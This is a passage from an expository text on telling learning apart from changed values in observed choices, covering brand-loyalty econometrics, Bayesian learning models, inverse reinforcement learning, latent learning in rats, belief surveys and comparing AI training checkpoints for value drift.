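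Suppose one household picks A 80 percent of the time and another picks it 20 percent of the time, and neither is influenced by its past purchases. If we pool their purchases, A follows A 68 percent of the time but follows B only 32 percent of the time. This difference arises because a purchase of A means the buyer is probably the first household, but it looks as if buying A makes people buy it again.

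Now suppose instead that neither household prefers either brand, but buying a brand adds 0.75 to its value on the next trip. With softmax choice and $\beta = 1$, which the rest of this section assumes, each household repeats its last brand 68 percent of the time. Pairs of purchases look exactly as they did before, but runs of three do not:

| Three purchases in a row | Lasting differences in taste | Loyalty |
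|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 26% | 23% |
| A, A, B | 8% | 11% |
| A, B, A | 8% | 5% |
| A, B, B | 8% | 11% |

If tastes are stable and past purchases have no effect, a household's purchases are equally likely to come in any order, so AAB and ABA are equally common. With loyalty, AAB is about twice as common as ABA, because ABA requires the household to switch twice. The other half of the runs start with B and mirror these.

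Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, used the same idea on real purchases. They followed 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice between 1993 and 1995. In their model, the value of brand $j$ to a household on trip $t$ is

$$u_{jt} = \alpha_j - \eta\, p_{jt} + \gamma\, \mathbf{1}\{\ell_t = j\}$$

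where $\alpha_j$ is the household's lasting taste for the brand, $p_{jt}$ is the price, $\eta$ is the household's sensitivity to price, and $\ell_t$ is the brand it bought last. The last term adds $\gamma$ to the value of that brand. Every household has its own $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$.

Economists usually assume that tastes follow a bell curve across households, which can create spurious loyalty. If half the households love a brand and half dislike it, a single bell curve understates how much they differ, and the remaining persistence shows up as a positive $\gamma$. Tastes for Shedd's margarine did have two peaks. Dubé and colleagues therefore combined several bell curves, which can approximate almost any distribution. Adding $\gamma$ still improved the fit. For orange juice, it raised the log probability of the data under the model by 94, which is overwhelming evidence. When the researchers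 shuffled the order of the shopping trips and refitted the model, the improvement disappeared, as it should if the order matters.

A pattern in the order of a household's purchases doesn't prove that one purchase influences the next, because the household's tastes may drift for some other reason. If it prefers B for a few months, its purchases of B will cluster in those months even if none of them causes the next. This is also a value change, but buying the product didn't cause it.

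Discounts help separate drift from a true effect of past purchases, because a price cut leads households to buy a brand for reasons unrelated to drift in their tastes. If drift explains the runs, a household that switched because of a discount should switch back when the discount ends. Tropicana made up 57 percent of the orange juice purchases, but households that had last bought it at a discount chose it again 83 percent of the time. The 83 percent includes households that like Tropicana anyway, so Dubé and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ separately for purchases that followed a discounted one. For orange juice, $\gamma$ was almost the same as after other purchases, and for margarine it was slightly lower. Drifting tastes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

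Stockpiling can also link one purchase to the next, but it mainly affects when and how much a household buys. More than 80 percent of the purchases were of a single unit, which suggests that few households were stockpiling.

For the median household, having bought a brand last time was worth 28 percent of the average price for margarine and 21 percent for orange juice. We can't tell from the model whether buying a brand makes a household like it more or whether the household has always disliked switching, because a bonus for repeating and a penalty for switching lead to the same choices. In the second case the household's values never changed, so evidence for loyalty in this model isn't necessarily evidence for value change.

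### The purchases before the record begins

A household's first recorded purchase may depend on the brand it bought before the record began, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Economists call this the *initial-conditions problem*. Even when the analyst knows the earlier brand, they can't treat it as random, because a household that loves A probably bought A just before the record began.

One common shortcut assumes that the household has no loyalty at the first recorded purchase. If loyalty did affect that purchase, the model attributes the effect to taste and underestimates loyalty. The other uses the first recorded purchase to set the household's initial loyalty, but assumes that this loyalty is unrelated to the household's tastes. When the household keeps buying the same brand, the model then attributes some of the effect of taste to loyalty and overestimates loyalty.

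Simonov, Dubé and colleagues measured both errors in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (2019). They simulated 30 shopping trips for each of 2,000 households with an average $\gamma$ of 1, then applied the same methods to real margarine purchases.

| Data | Estimate if loyalty starts at zero | Estimate if initial loyalty is unrelated to taste | Corrected estimate |
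|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated households, true average 1 | 0.76 | 3.04 | 1.07 |
| The 429 margarine households | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| 1,829 margarine households, 2006 to 2011 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |
| The 713 of these with at least ten purchases | 0.79 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

These differences are large. A household choosing between two otherwise equally attractive brands would repeat its last brand 66 percent of the time with a $\gamma$ of 0.67, 76 percent with a $\gamma$ of 1.14, and 96 percent with a $\gamma$ of 3.10.

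A longer record reduces the problem, but only if it is very long. In the simulation, 45 percent of households never changed their loyalty during the 30 trips, so the guess about their initial loyalty affected everything the model inferred about them. The shortcuts came close to the truth only when every household had made 100 purchases, which would take well over a decade for margarine.

To correct the error, Simonov and colleagues start from a guess about a household's tastes and work out how often such a household would be loyal to each brand in the long run. They draw the household's starting loyalty from those frequencies, revise the guess, and repeat. They conclude that the earlier margarine study, which three of them had written, understated loyalty. Their corrected estimate implies that 0.67 was about 40 percent too low.

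The correction assumes that the household's choices had already settled into a stable pattern before the record began. That is plausible for margarine brands that have been on the shelf for years, but not for a new product that people are still learning about. The correction is therefore least suitable for new products, where learning matters most.

For a quick check, an analyst can run both shortcuts and compare their estimates. In simulations with positive loyalty, the true value lay between the two estimates, and in simulations with no loyalty both were close to zero. Simonov and colleagues have no formal proof that the estimates always bound the true value, and the bounds failed in a simulation where households strongly preferred to switch.

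### Estimating loyalty without a model of tastes

The methods above have to assume something about how tastes vary across households. *Fixed-effects* methods let each household have any tastes. The analyst can't simply estimate every household's tastes along with the loyalty effect, because a handful of purchases reveals little about a household's tastes, and the resulting errors bias the estimate of loyalty. Adding more households doesn't help, since each one brings new tastes to estimate.

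Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, instead derive equations from which the tastes cancel. Under softmax, a household's lasting tastes contribute equally to a set of purchases in whatever order they come, so comparing different orders can isolate the effect of past purchases. Suppose there are two brands whose prices never change, and consider the next three purchases, $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$, of households that have just bought A. One of the equations then simplifies to

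$$P(Y_1 = A) = P(Y_2 = A) + \left(e^{2\gamma} - 1\right) P(Y_1 = B,\, Y_2 = A,\, Y_3 = B)$$

This holds for any mixture of tastes, provided that $\gamma$ is the same for everyone. In the first two-household example, 68 percent of those who have just bought A buy it on the next trip and 68 percent on the trip after that, because a stable taste predicts purchases equally well one or two trips ahead. The two sides match only if $\gamma$ is zero. In the loyalty example, the share falls from 68 percent on the next trip to 56.5 percent on the one after, because the effect of a single past purchase fades, and 3.3 percent of households buy B, then A, then B. Solving the equation gives a $\gamma$ of 0.75, the correct value.

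Dano and colleagues applied their full method, which allows for changing prices and more options, to the soft drinks that 8,100 American households bought in 2019. About 59 percent of purchases were in the same category, such as cola or citrus, as the household's previous purchase. In a model that accounted for a household's income, size and race, but not for its unobserved tastes, the estimated loyalty effects for the five categories were between 1.5 and 2.5. When tastes were left unrestricted, the estimates fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. The estimated effect of price hardly changed.

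Most of the apparent loyalty to a kind of soft drink was probably stable taste. This doesn't contradict the margarine results. The higher soft drink estimates came from a model that barely allowed for differences in taste, whereas Dubé and colleagues had allowed for them from the start. The soft drink categories are also flavors rather than brands. Someone who switches from Coke to Pepsi counts as buying cola again, so a household could be very loyal to a brand without any loyalty to its flavor.

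Both studies assume softmax and a specific formula for loyalty. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, ask what can be learned from the data without assuming either. They count a household as loyal to A on a given trip if it would buy A when its last purchase was A, but something else when its last purchase was another brand. The data include only one of these two choices. They prove that purchases alone can never rule out zero loyalty, because each household may have wanted whatever it bought at the time, regardless of what it had bought before.

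For example, suppose half of all households buy A three times, and the other half buy A once and then B twice. On the last trip, everyone repeats their previous brand, so the share of loyal households could be anything from none to all.

Prices can narrow this range. Suppose that on the second trip B was expensive for the first half of the households and cheap for the second half, which is why only the second half switched. On the last trip, both halves faced the same prices. If past prices matter now only through the brand a household last bought, the two halves should respond to past purchases in the same way. On the last trip, every household chose the brand it had last bought. Each half's choices therefore show what the other half would have done with a different past, so every household must have been loyal.

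Kong and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight kinds of product, including coffee, yogurt and margarine. Using only past prices as extra information, they found that the lower bound on loyalty to the leading brand was above zero in every category. With two more assumptions, loyalty accounted for at least 10.8 percent and at most 72.2 percent of choices across the categories. These ranges are wide, but they require much weaker assumptions than the single estimates from softmax models.

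The result still depends on past prices having no other effect. Dubé and colleagues point out that shoppers may use past prices to predict future ones, so a discount last month could affect today's purchase without creating any loyalty.

One of the two additional assumptions is that households' response to their past purchases doesn't change over time. Kong and colleagues say this excludes learning, because a learner's response should change as she gains experience. They chose established products to make the assumption plausible, and in most categories the data didn't contradict it, but they acknowledge they can't test it directly. Their results are better evidence that past purchases affect later ones than that this effect isn't due to learning.

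### What a learner's purchases should look like

To separate learning from loyalty, we need a model of learning that makes different predictions. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane published the standard one in 1996, and Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, use it as the framework for a survey of later work. In this model, a shopper doesn't know the quality of brand $j$, which is $Q_j$. Before trying the brand, she believes that

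$$Q_j \sim N(Q_{j0},\, \sigma_0^2)$$

Each time she uses it, she experiences a quality of

$$x_{jt} = Q_j + \xi_{jt}, \qquad \xi_{jt} \sim N(0,\, \sigma_\xi^2)$$

The noise $\xi_{jt}$ is there because one use doesn't fully reveal quality. A detergent may work on most stains but not on today's, and the same cereal can taste better on some days than others. After $N$ uses with an average experience of $\bar{x}_j$, Bayes' rule gives her an estimate and a remaining uncertainty of

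$$\hat{Q}_{jN} = \frac{\kappa\, Q_{j0} + N \bar{x}_j}{\kappa + N}, \qquad \sigma_{N}^2 = \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\kappa + N}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Her estimate is a weighted average of her initial belief and her experience, and $\kappa$ is the number of uses that would count as much as the initial belief. In the full model she also learns from advertisements, which are additional noisy signals.

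If she dislikes risk, she will prefer a brand she knows well to an equally good one she doesn't. In a simple form, the value of buying the brand is

$$v_{j} = \hat{Q}_{jN} - \rho\left(\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_\xi^2\right) - \eta\, p_{j}$$

where $\rho$ is how much she dislikes uncertainty. If her initial beliefs were right on average, another purchase leaves $\hat{Q}_{jN}$ unchanged on average. But it always makes her more certain, which raises the value of the brand by

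$$\rho\left(\sigma_N^2 - \sigma_{N+1}^2\right) = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_\xi^2}{(\kappa + N)(\kappa + N + 1)}$$

With $\rho$ and both variances set to 1, her first purchase adds 0.5 to the brand's value, her second adds 0.17, her third 0.08, and her thirtieth about 0.001. One bad experience gets half the weight in her estimate after the first purchase, but only 1/31 after the thirtieth. A loyalty premium of 0.5, by contrast, can be as strong after the thirtieth purchase as after the first.

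The timing of purchases provides another test. A Bayesian learner's choices should depend on how many times it has used each product and how those uses went, not on when they happened. Suppose a household has bought both A and B dozens of times, usually prefers A, and buys B once because it is on sale. If the household is a learner, it finds out almost nothing new and goes back to A. Under the loyalty model, its bonus moves from A to B, so the household is likely to keep buying B for a while, even at full price.

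These predictions are useful, but an analyst shouldn't treat a shrinking effect as proof of learning, because loyalty might also weaken as people get bored with a brand. Nor does learning always make people repeat a purchase. A shopper who plans ahead may buy an unfamiliar brand partly to find out whether she likes it. If she is indifferent to risk, she chooses a new brand $n$ over an old one $o$ when

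$$\hat{Q}_n - \eta\, p_n + G > Q_o - \eta\, p_o$$

where $G$ is the value of what she expects to learn and use in later purchases. Trying the brand reduces $G$, because there is less left to learn. Her first purchase can therefore make a second one less likely, which in a record of purchases looks like a taste for variety.

Erdem and Keane found that their learning model fitted purchases better than a popular alternative, which treats loyalty as a weighted average of past purchases, with recent ones counting most. Ching and colleagues call this striking, because a model that imposes a theory usually fits worse than a flexible formula. The result is evidence that learning describes those purchases well, but only compared with that formula for loyalty.

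### Testing for learning in established products

Dubé and colleagues chose not to fit a full learning model. They argued that if a model with normal beliefs and normal signals fits badly, the fault may lie with those assumptions and not with the idea that people learn. They tested the shrinking effect directly instead, by adding the number of times the household had already bought the brand during the study, $E_{jt}$:

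$$u_{jt} = \alpha_j - \eta\, p_{jt} + \gamma_1\, \mathbf{1}\{\ell_t = j\} + \gamma_2\, \mathbf{1}\{\ell_t = j\}\, E_{jt} + \lambda E_{jt}$$

If learning explains why households repeat purchases, $\gamma_2$ should be negative, because the last purchase should matter less as experience builds up. Its estimated values across households centered on zero for both products. Adding the term improved the fit only slightly for margarine and made it worse for orange juice.

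They also compared households whose main shopper was over 35 with younger ones, expecting older shoppers to have less to learn, and found no clear difference in loyalty. Age is a crude measure of experience with margarine, and the estimate for orange juice was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

People might also repeat purchases to avoid searching for alternatives. If so, shop displays for other brands should weaken their attachment to the brand they last bought, because a display makes a rival easy to find. Displays did increase sales of the orange juice they promoted, but they had almost no effect on the estimated attachment to the previous brand.

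These results are good evidence that the households were not learning much during the study, but little evidence about whether they had learned before it. The count $E_{jt}$ starts at zero when the record begins, although some shoppers had probably been buying margarine for decades. If a household had already bought a brand 50 times, then under the learning model above, the next purchase would add about 0.0004 to the brand's value, far too little for any test to detect.

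A seemingly stable taste may therefore be the result of learning that finished long ago. Ching and colleagues doubt that people are born with brand preferences, and suggest that people develop them through different experiences. In their model, two shoppers who start with the same beliefs can end up preferring different brands because one had a few lucky first tries. In that case, the parameter $\alpha_j$ in a purchase model measures each shopper's current estimate of quality, not her reward. An analyst who treats $\alpha_j$ as a basic preference would miss that new information could still change it.

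### New products and measured beliefs

Learning is easier to detect when a product is new. Daniel Ackerberg studied purchases of Yoplait 150, a newly introduced yogurt, and compared how advertisements affected people who had already bought it and people who hadn't. Advertisements that tell people what a yogurt is like should mainly affect those who have never tried it, because the others already know, while advertisements that make the brand more prestigious should affect both groups. He found that the advertisements mainly affected people who hadn't bought the yogurt, and concluded that they worked by giving people information about it.

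This is stronger evidence than repeat purchases alone, because the two explanations predict different responses to something outside the household's control. It isn't conclusive, though. An advertisement that creates a desire for a product may also have the most effect on people who haven't yet formed a habit. And evidence that advertisements inform people doesn't rule out that a purchase changes taste.

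Matthew Osborne estimated learning and switching costs together, using purchases of laundry detergent in a market that new products had entered, and found evidence of both. This is probably the most realistic approach, since a household can learn about a new detergent and also be reluctant to leave the one it bought last. New products help separate the two because a household can learn a lot from a first trial but very little from buying a familiar brand again. If households tend to repeat purchases of familiar brands, learning is unlikely to be the reason.

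The split between learning, loyalty and stable taste depends on what the model assumes about tastes. Dubé and colleagues note that the 2007 version of Osborne's study assumed that tastes were normally distributed and that a household's different tastes were uncorrelated. If that assumption understates how much households differ, the model could attribute some of the remaining persistence in their purchases to switching costs or learning.

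Sangwoo Shin, Sanjog Misra and Dan Horsky (2012) showed how serious this problem can be for learning models. They combined purchase records for established products with a survey that asked the same households what they thought of the brands. A learning model found substantial learning without the survey data, but very little once they were included. Without them, the model had probably assumed that households' initial beliefs were more similar than they were. If a household already likes A and the model doesn't account for this, it can explain the household's repeated purchases of A only by attributing them to repeated good experiences. Simonov and colleagues compare this to the initial-conditions problem, because in both cases a wrong assumption about where people started distorts the estimate of what happened next.

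| Study | Products | Main evidence about learning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerberg | A new yogurt | Response to advertisements before and after trying it | Learning |
| Osborne | Detergents, some of them new | Purchases after a first trial | Learning and switching costs |
| Shin and colleagues | Established products | A survey of what households thought of the brands | Little learning |
| Dubé and colleagues | Established margarine and orange juice | Whether the effect of a purchase shrinks with experience | Loyalty, with no clear sign of learning |

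The age of the products explains much of the disagreement between these studies. People can learn a lot from their first purchases of a new yogurt but almost nothing from their fiftieth purchase of a familiar margarine. This pattern also fits Moshkin and Shachar's finding that learning explained why people kept watching the same television programs, since new programs appear all the time.

The age of the products can't explain everything, because Shin and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the same products with and without their survey data. An analyst who finds evidence of learning about an established brand should therefore suspect the starting beliefs assumed in the model before concluding that people are still learning what the brand is like.

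### How far purchases can separate the explanations

Ching and colleagues acknowledge that separating learning from habits, stockpiling and other causes of persistence is still a central difficulty. One reason is that analysts don't see the signals a shopper receives, such as how much she enjoyed a cereal. Researchers usually assume these signals are normally distributed because that keeps the formulas simple. Ching and colleagues doubt that choices alone could identify a more flexible distribution.

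People may also forget. Suppose a shopper's memory of each past use loses a fifth of its weight between one shopping trip and the next. Even if she buys the brand every time, her memories never add up to more than five fresh experiences. With the variances above, each new use keeps getting about a sixth of the weight in her estimate. Recent purchases therefore always matter more than older ones, and the effect of a new purchase never shrinks to nothing. We would expect a similar pattern from loyalty. The absence of a shrinking effect in the margarine and orange juice data is therefore evidence against a shopper with a perfect memory, but not against one who learns and forgets.

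Newer work has made more progress on differences in taste between households than on learning. Dano and colleagues place no restrictions on each household's tastes, but in their model only the most recent purchase affects the next one. A learning model needs the total number of past uses, and they leave richer forms of dependence to future research. Their framework does let the effect of the last purchase vary over time, so an analyst could check whether it shrinks in the months after a product's launch. However, their proof that the effect can be identified covers only a model in which it is constant.

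Ching and colleagues recommend measuring people's perceptions and expectations directly, as Shin and colleagues did with their survey. Suppose a household tries brand B during a sale and then keeps buying it at full price. Its purchases would look the same whether it had learned that B was better than it expected or had become loyal to B. If the household reported before the sale that it expected B to be poor, and afterward that B was better than it had thought, learning is the more likely explanation. Loyalty is more likely if it had already rated B accurately before the sale.

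## Designing a probe that separates the two explanations

When learning and value change predict the same choices, an analyst who can intervene could use a *probe*. This is a deliberate change in information, environment or options to which a fixed-reward learner and a person with changed values should respond differently.

The analyst can calculate in advance how much a probe should reveal. If the explanations give a response $y$ the probabilities $P_L(y)$ and $P_V(y)$, and the person really is a learner, each response provides on average

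$$D = \sum_y P_L(y)\, \log \frac{P_L(y)}{P_V(y)}$$

units of evidence, called nats. Each nat multiplies the odds in favor of learning by about 2.7. If both explanations predict the same response, $D$ is zero.

### Supplying the missing information early

By week 10, it is too late to inform the man whose choice of café A fell from 73 to 27 percent, because both explanations now predict that he mostly picks B. The analyst needs people who are still in his week 1 position. Suppose that newcomers to the area resemble him as he was then, and that the analyst tells them everything he could have found out in ten weeks of visits. If he was learning, the informed newcomers should choose B 73 percent of the time. If his values changed, the newcomers still have his old values and should choose A 73 percent of the time. Each choice then provides

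$$D = 0.73 \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} + 0.27 \log\frac{0.27}{0.73} \approx 0.46$$

nats. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, so the analyst needs about seven choices on average.

Seven choices won't always be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Each choice of B multiplies the odds of learning by 2.7 and each choice of A divides them by 2.7, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 either way requires one café to lead by three. If the learning explanation is true, B will lead by at least three after seven choices 71 percent of the time, but A will be ahead 9 percent of the time. It's better to continue until either café leads by three, which takes about six choices on average and gives the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time.

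The probe assumes that people believe what the analyst tells them. If nobody does, newcomers who merely lack information will keep choosing A, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the man's values changed. If half believe it, learners will choose each café half the time, so each choice will provide only 0.12 nats and the analyst will need about 25 newcomers. The analyst could also make the opposite error. A leaflet about how café B treats its farmers might make people care about farmers and switch to B, even if they hadn't lacked any information about the coffee.

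An analyst can check for both problems by measuring beliefs as well as choices. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked undergraduates at New York University what they expected to earn with each major, how likely they were to graduate in each field, and what they thought other people earned. The researchers then gave the students accurate figures for the population and asked again. Many students had overestimated or underestimated average earnings, and they revised their expectations of their own earnings in sensible directions.

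In a simplified form of their model, the value of major $k$ to a student is

$$V_k = \gamma_k + \alpha \log a_k + F_k$$

where $\gamma_k$ is her taste for the major, $a_k$ is how able she thinks she is in it, and $F_k$ is the value of the life she expects after graduating. New figures on earnings change $F_k$ but not $\gamma_k$, so comparing each student's answers before and after removes her taste from the calculation. This made a large difference. Students who like a major also tend to expect higher earnings from it, so comparing different students at one date exaggerates how much earnings matter.

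When students chose a major, a 1 percent rise in a major's expected earnings in every later period raised the probability of choosing it by only 0.03 to 0.07 percent on average. An analyst can use a figure like this to set an upper bound on how much of a trend could be explained by learning. Suppose that students come to expect 10 percent higher earnings from an economics degree, and the number choosing economics rises by a quarter. The change in expected earnings would account for a rise of less than 1 percent, so most of the growth must have another cause.

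The students reported probabilities instead of making final choices. The method assumes that their tastes stayed the same between rounds, which is much more plausible for a survey than for ten weeks of coffee choices.

### Varying the environment

Information probes address mistaken beliefs about outcomes, but even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, rewards that differ by potential shaping can produce the same policy. Observing the same agent in a second environment can separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to.

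Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove when two environments are enough. The environments have the same situations, actions and reward, but differ in what actions lead to or in how much the agent discounts the future. The environments are *value-distinguishing* if the equations

$$w(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[w(s') \mid s,a\right] = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma}\, \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[\tilde{w}(s') \mid s,a\right] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

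hold only when at least one of the potential functions $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ is constant. (The tildes mark the second environment.) In that case, either no single reward explains both policies, or the policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

Consider again the freelancer who wakes up rested or tired, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. In his old job, working left him tired the next morning. Suppose the analyst also observes him in a job that never tires him, including some days when he arrives tired. His log-odds of working rather than resting are as follows:

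| | Old job | Job that never tires him |
|---|---|---|
| When he is rested | 0.62 | 2 |
| When he is tired | −0.38 | 1 |

In the new job, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow, so the log-odds are differences in immediate reward. Working is worth 2 more than resting when he is rested, and 1 more when he is tired. In the old job, both log-odds are 1.38 lower, which must be the discounted loss from waking up tired. A rested morning is therefore worth 1.38/0.9, or 1.53, more to him than a tired one. The analyst can combine this with how often he rests to calculate that a day off is worth 1 more when he is rested than when he is tired, which leaves only an added constant unknown. The result matches the earlier spring estimate and rules out the autumn one.

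The theorem assumes that the agent has the same reward in both environments, so it can't be used to compare spring in one job with autumn in the other. Suppose that between the seasons, working becomes worth 1 more to the freelancer whether he is rested or tired, and that the analyst sees only the old job in spring and only the new one in autumn. The autumn log-odds are 3 and 2. One constant reward still fits all the observations, because he might always have liked working that much and disliked being tired more than the analyst had thought, so the analyst would miss the change. To test whether his reward has changed, the analyst has to observe both jobs in spring and both again in autumn, estimate a reward for each season, and check whether the two differ by more than a constant.

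The environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the new job reduced his chance of waking up tired after work only from 100 to 90 percent, he would work on 68 percent of his rested days instead of 65. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of days in each job.

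An experimenter who can freely choose an agent's environments can learn its reward quickly. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent always takes the best action, and the experimenter decides where each action leads. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations by having the agent choose between pairs of them. For each other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability $\alpha$ and the best one otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent gives that situation's place on a scale from worst to best. One experiment can test many situations at once, and each experiment halves the remaining possibilities, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ situations and a precision of $\epsilon$. For 100 situations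 and a precision of 1 percent, about 20 experiments are enough.

The method measures rewards relative to the best and worst situations. If the best situation becomes less attractive between measurements, the others will seem to have improved even if the agent feels the same about them.

Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always heads for square $x$ may care only about $x$, or may also get a smaller reward from square $y$ on the way. The experimenter can find out whether the agent will ever settle for $y$ by moving walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4. In their simulations, where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze was still off by more than 5 on some reward, on average.

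Both results assume that the agent already knows how each environment works, which a learner may not. Changing the environment can even turn an expert into a learner. If the freelancer expects the new job to be as tiring as the old one, he will at first work on 65 percent of his rested days instead of 88 percent. Once he finds out that it isn't tiring, he will work more, and an analyst who assumed he knew this from the start will wrongly conclude that he has come to enjoy work more. The analyst should explain each environment, let the person practice, and use only the choices made after behavior has settled. Even then, a mistaken belief about something that both environments share can look like a preference, so the analyst may also need an information probe.

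### Changing the payoff and timing the response

A clerk's reports are full of errors in spring and accurate by autumn. She may have learned how to write them, or she may have started to care about accuracy. Offering her a bonus for accurate reports in spring would have helped distinguish the two. Her errors should have fallen almost at once if she already had the skill but didn't care, and only as fast as a beginner can learn if she lacked the skill.

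*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes a 1930 experiment in which the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik applied this logic to rats. Three groups of hungry rats ran a difficult maze every day while the experimenters counted their wrong turns. The first group found food at the end of every successful run. The second never found any. The third found food only from day 11 onward.

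At the time, many psychologists believed that animals learn only when a reward strengthens a response. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that the rival camps agreed rats made fewer errors with practice and disagreed only about why. If learning required food, the rats in the last group should have started learning on day 11 and then improved as gradually as the regularly fed rats had.

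Instead, their errors fell sharply on day 12, the first run on which they could expect food. They soon did as well as the rats that had been getting food all along, and Ormrod reports that they even did better. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* notes that the rats that never got food improved only a little over the 17 days. Tolman concluded that the unfed rats had been learning the maze without showing it, which he called *latent learning*. On this view, food gave them a reason to use what they already knew.

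The argument depends on the regularly fed rats, which show how long rats take to learn the maze when they have a reason to. An analyst studying the clerk would need a similar comparison, such as new clerks who receive the bonus from their first day. If most of them write accurate reports by their second day, her quick improvement doesn't show that she already had the skill.

A quick response is better evidence than a slow one, because an animal may know a maze but not in a form it can use for a new goal. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reviews experiments by Karn and Munn in which the kind of exposure rats had before any reward strongly affected how they later learned to reach it. Some rats had explored the maze until they reached the empty place where the food would later be, while others had only become used to being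 confined.

Behavior can also overshoot when a payoff changes. Ormrod describes an experiment by Elliott in which one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which they loved, and another ran for less appealing sunflower seeds. On day 10, the experimenter switched the first group to seeds. Those rats slowed down until they were running more slowly than the rats that had always received seeds. An analyst who measured value by running speed would have concluded that the groups valued seeds differently, when the difference probably came from disappointment. The analyst should therefore keep observing until any such effect fades.

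Psychologists use a related procedure called *outcome devaluation* to find out whether an action depends on the current value of its result. They train a rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they make that food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does. If it presses less than a rat whose food kept its value, it was pressing because it wanted the food. If it presses just as much, it was probably acting from habit, as rats often do after long training.

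This shows what a pure change in the value of an outcome looks like. The rat's belief about the lever stays the same, and its behavior changes before it has experienced any new result of pressing. (With the nausea drug, whether the rat now dislikes the food itself or expects it to cause illness is the familiar problem of basic and derived preferences.)

An analyst can't infer constant values from constant behavior, because a man may keep buying coffee at café A out of habit long after he has stopped preferring it. To find out why he goes, the analyst could give him a pastry before he leaves home. If he then goes to A less often, he was partly going for its pastries. If he goes just as often, either he doesn't care about the pastries or he is no longer thinking about why he goes. Closing his usual route for a week might help distinguish these two possibilities, because it would make him decide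 again where to go.

### Asking about beliefs and values separately

The woman who stopped reading the assistant's long answers could simply be asked two things. One is how likely she thinks the short version is to contain the fix. The other is how many extra minutes she would spend to understand a fix that she was certain to get either way. With the numbers used earlier, her answers would be:

| | Chance that the short version has the fix | Minutes she would spend to understand it | Chance she stops reading |
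|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2/3 | 3 | 27% |
| Autumn, if she learned | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| Autumn, if her values changed | 2/3 | 1 | 73% |

She makes the same choices in both autumns, but her answers differ. The question about minutes separates the two explanations because it describes the outcomes completely. If the analyst asked only whether she would rather read the long version or the short one, her answer would depend on both her beliefs and her values, as her choices do.

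The method assumes that she can judge her own beliefs and values and will report them honestly. It also assumes that she doesn't read anything into the description, such as that understanding the fix might save her time later. To prevent this, the analyst can state how much of her time later questions would take under each option. The analyst has to ask her the questions in both seasons, because in autumn she may misremember what she wanted in spring. Repeated ratings can also change when beliefs and values haven't, particularly if people make a choice between one rating and the next.

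An analyst may mistake anything they forget to ask about for taste. Wiswall and Zafar asked students about earnings, ability, hours of work, marriage and a future spouse's earnings, so they didn't have to assume that students' expectations were accurate. They attributed whatever the answers didn't explain to taste, which turned out to be the most important factor in choosing a major. It mattered much more for juniors than for freshmen and sophomores. Wiswall and Zafar interpret this difference as switching becoming harder, because a student who changes major late has to start again. Another analyst might instead conclude that students come to love their subjects.

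### Rerunning saved copies of an artificial agent

An experimenter may be able to probe an earlier version of a program, which is impossible with a person. Developers routinely save copies of a model's parameters during training, and an experimenter can give each copy, called a *checkpoint*, the same tasks as the finished model. The experimenter can also restart a checkpoint before every test, so that nothing carries over from the previous one.

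Suppose an early checkpoint of a travel-booking agent chooses the cheapest flights and a later one chooses flights with low emissions. The experimenter can give the early checkpoint the emissions figures that the later one has learned. If it then chooses the low-emission flights, it lacked information. If it still chooses the cheapest, it may give emissions less weight, or it may be unable to use the figures. To check its ability, the experimenter can instruct both checkpoints to minimize emissions. If the early one does this as well as the later one, a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference in their choices.

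Researchers have begun to compare checkpoints for changes in values, though not yet with all of these controls. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues put the same 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to checkpoints of four language models saved during *post-training*. In this stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred kinds of answers. The researchers collected five responses to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each one as supporting, neutral or opposed.

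Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral response about immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral response but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points.

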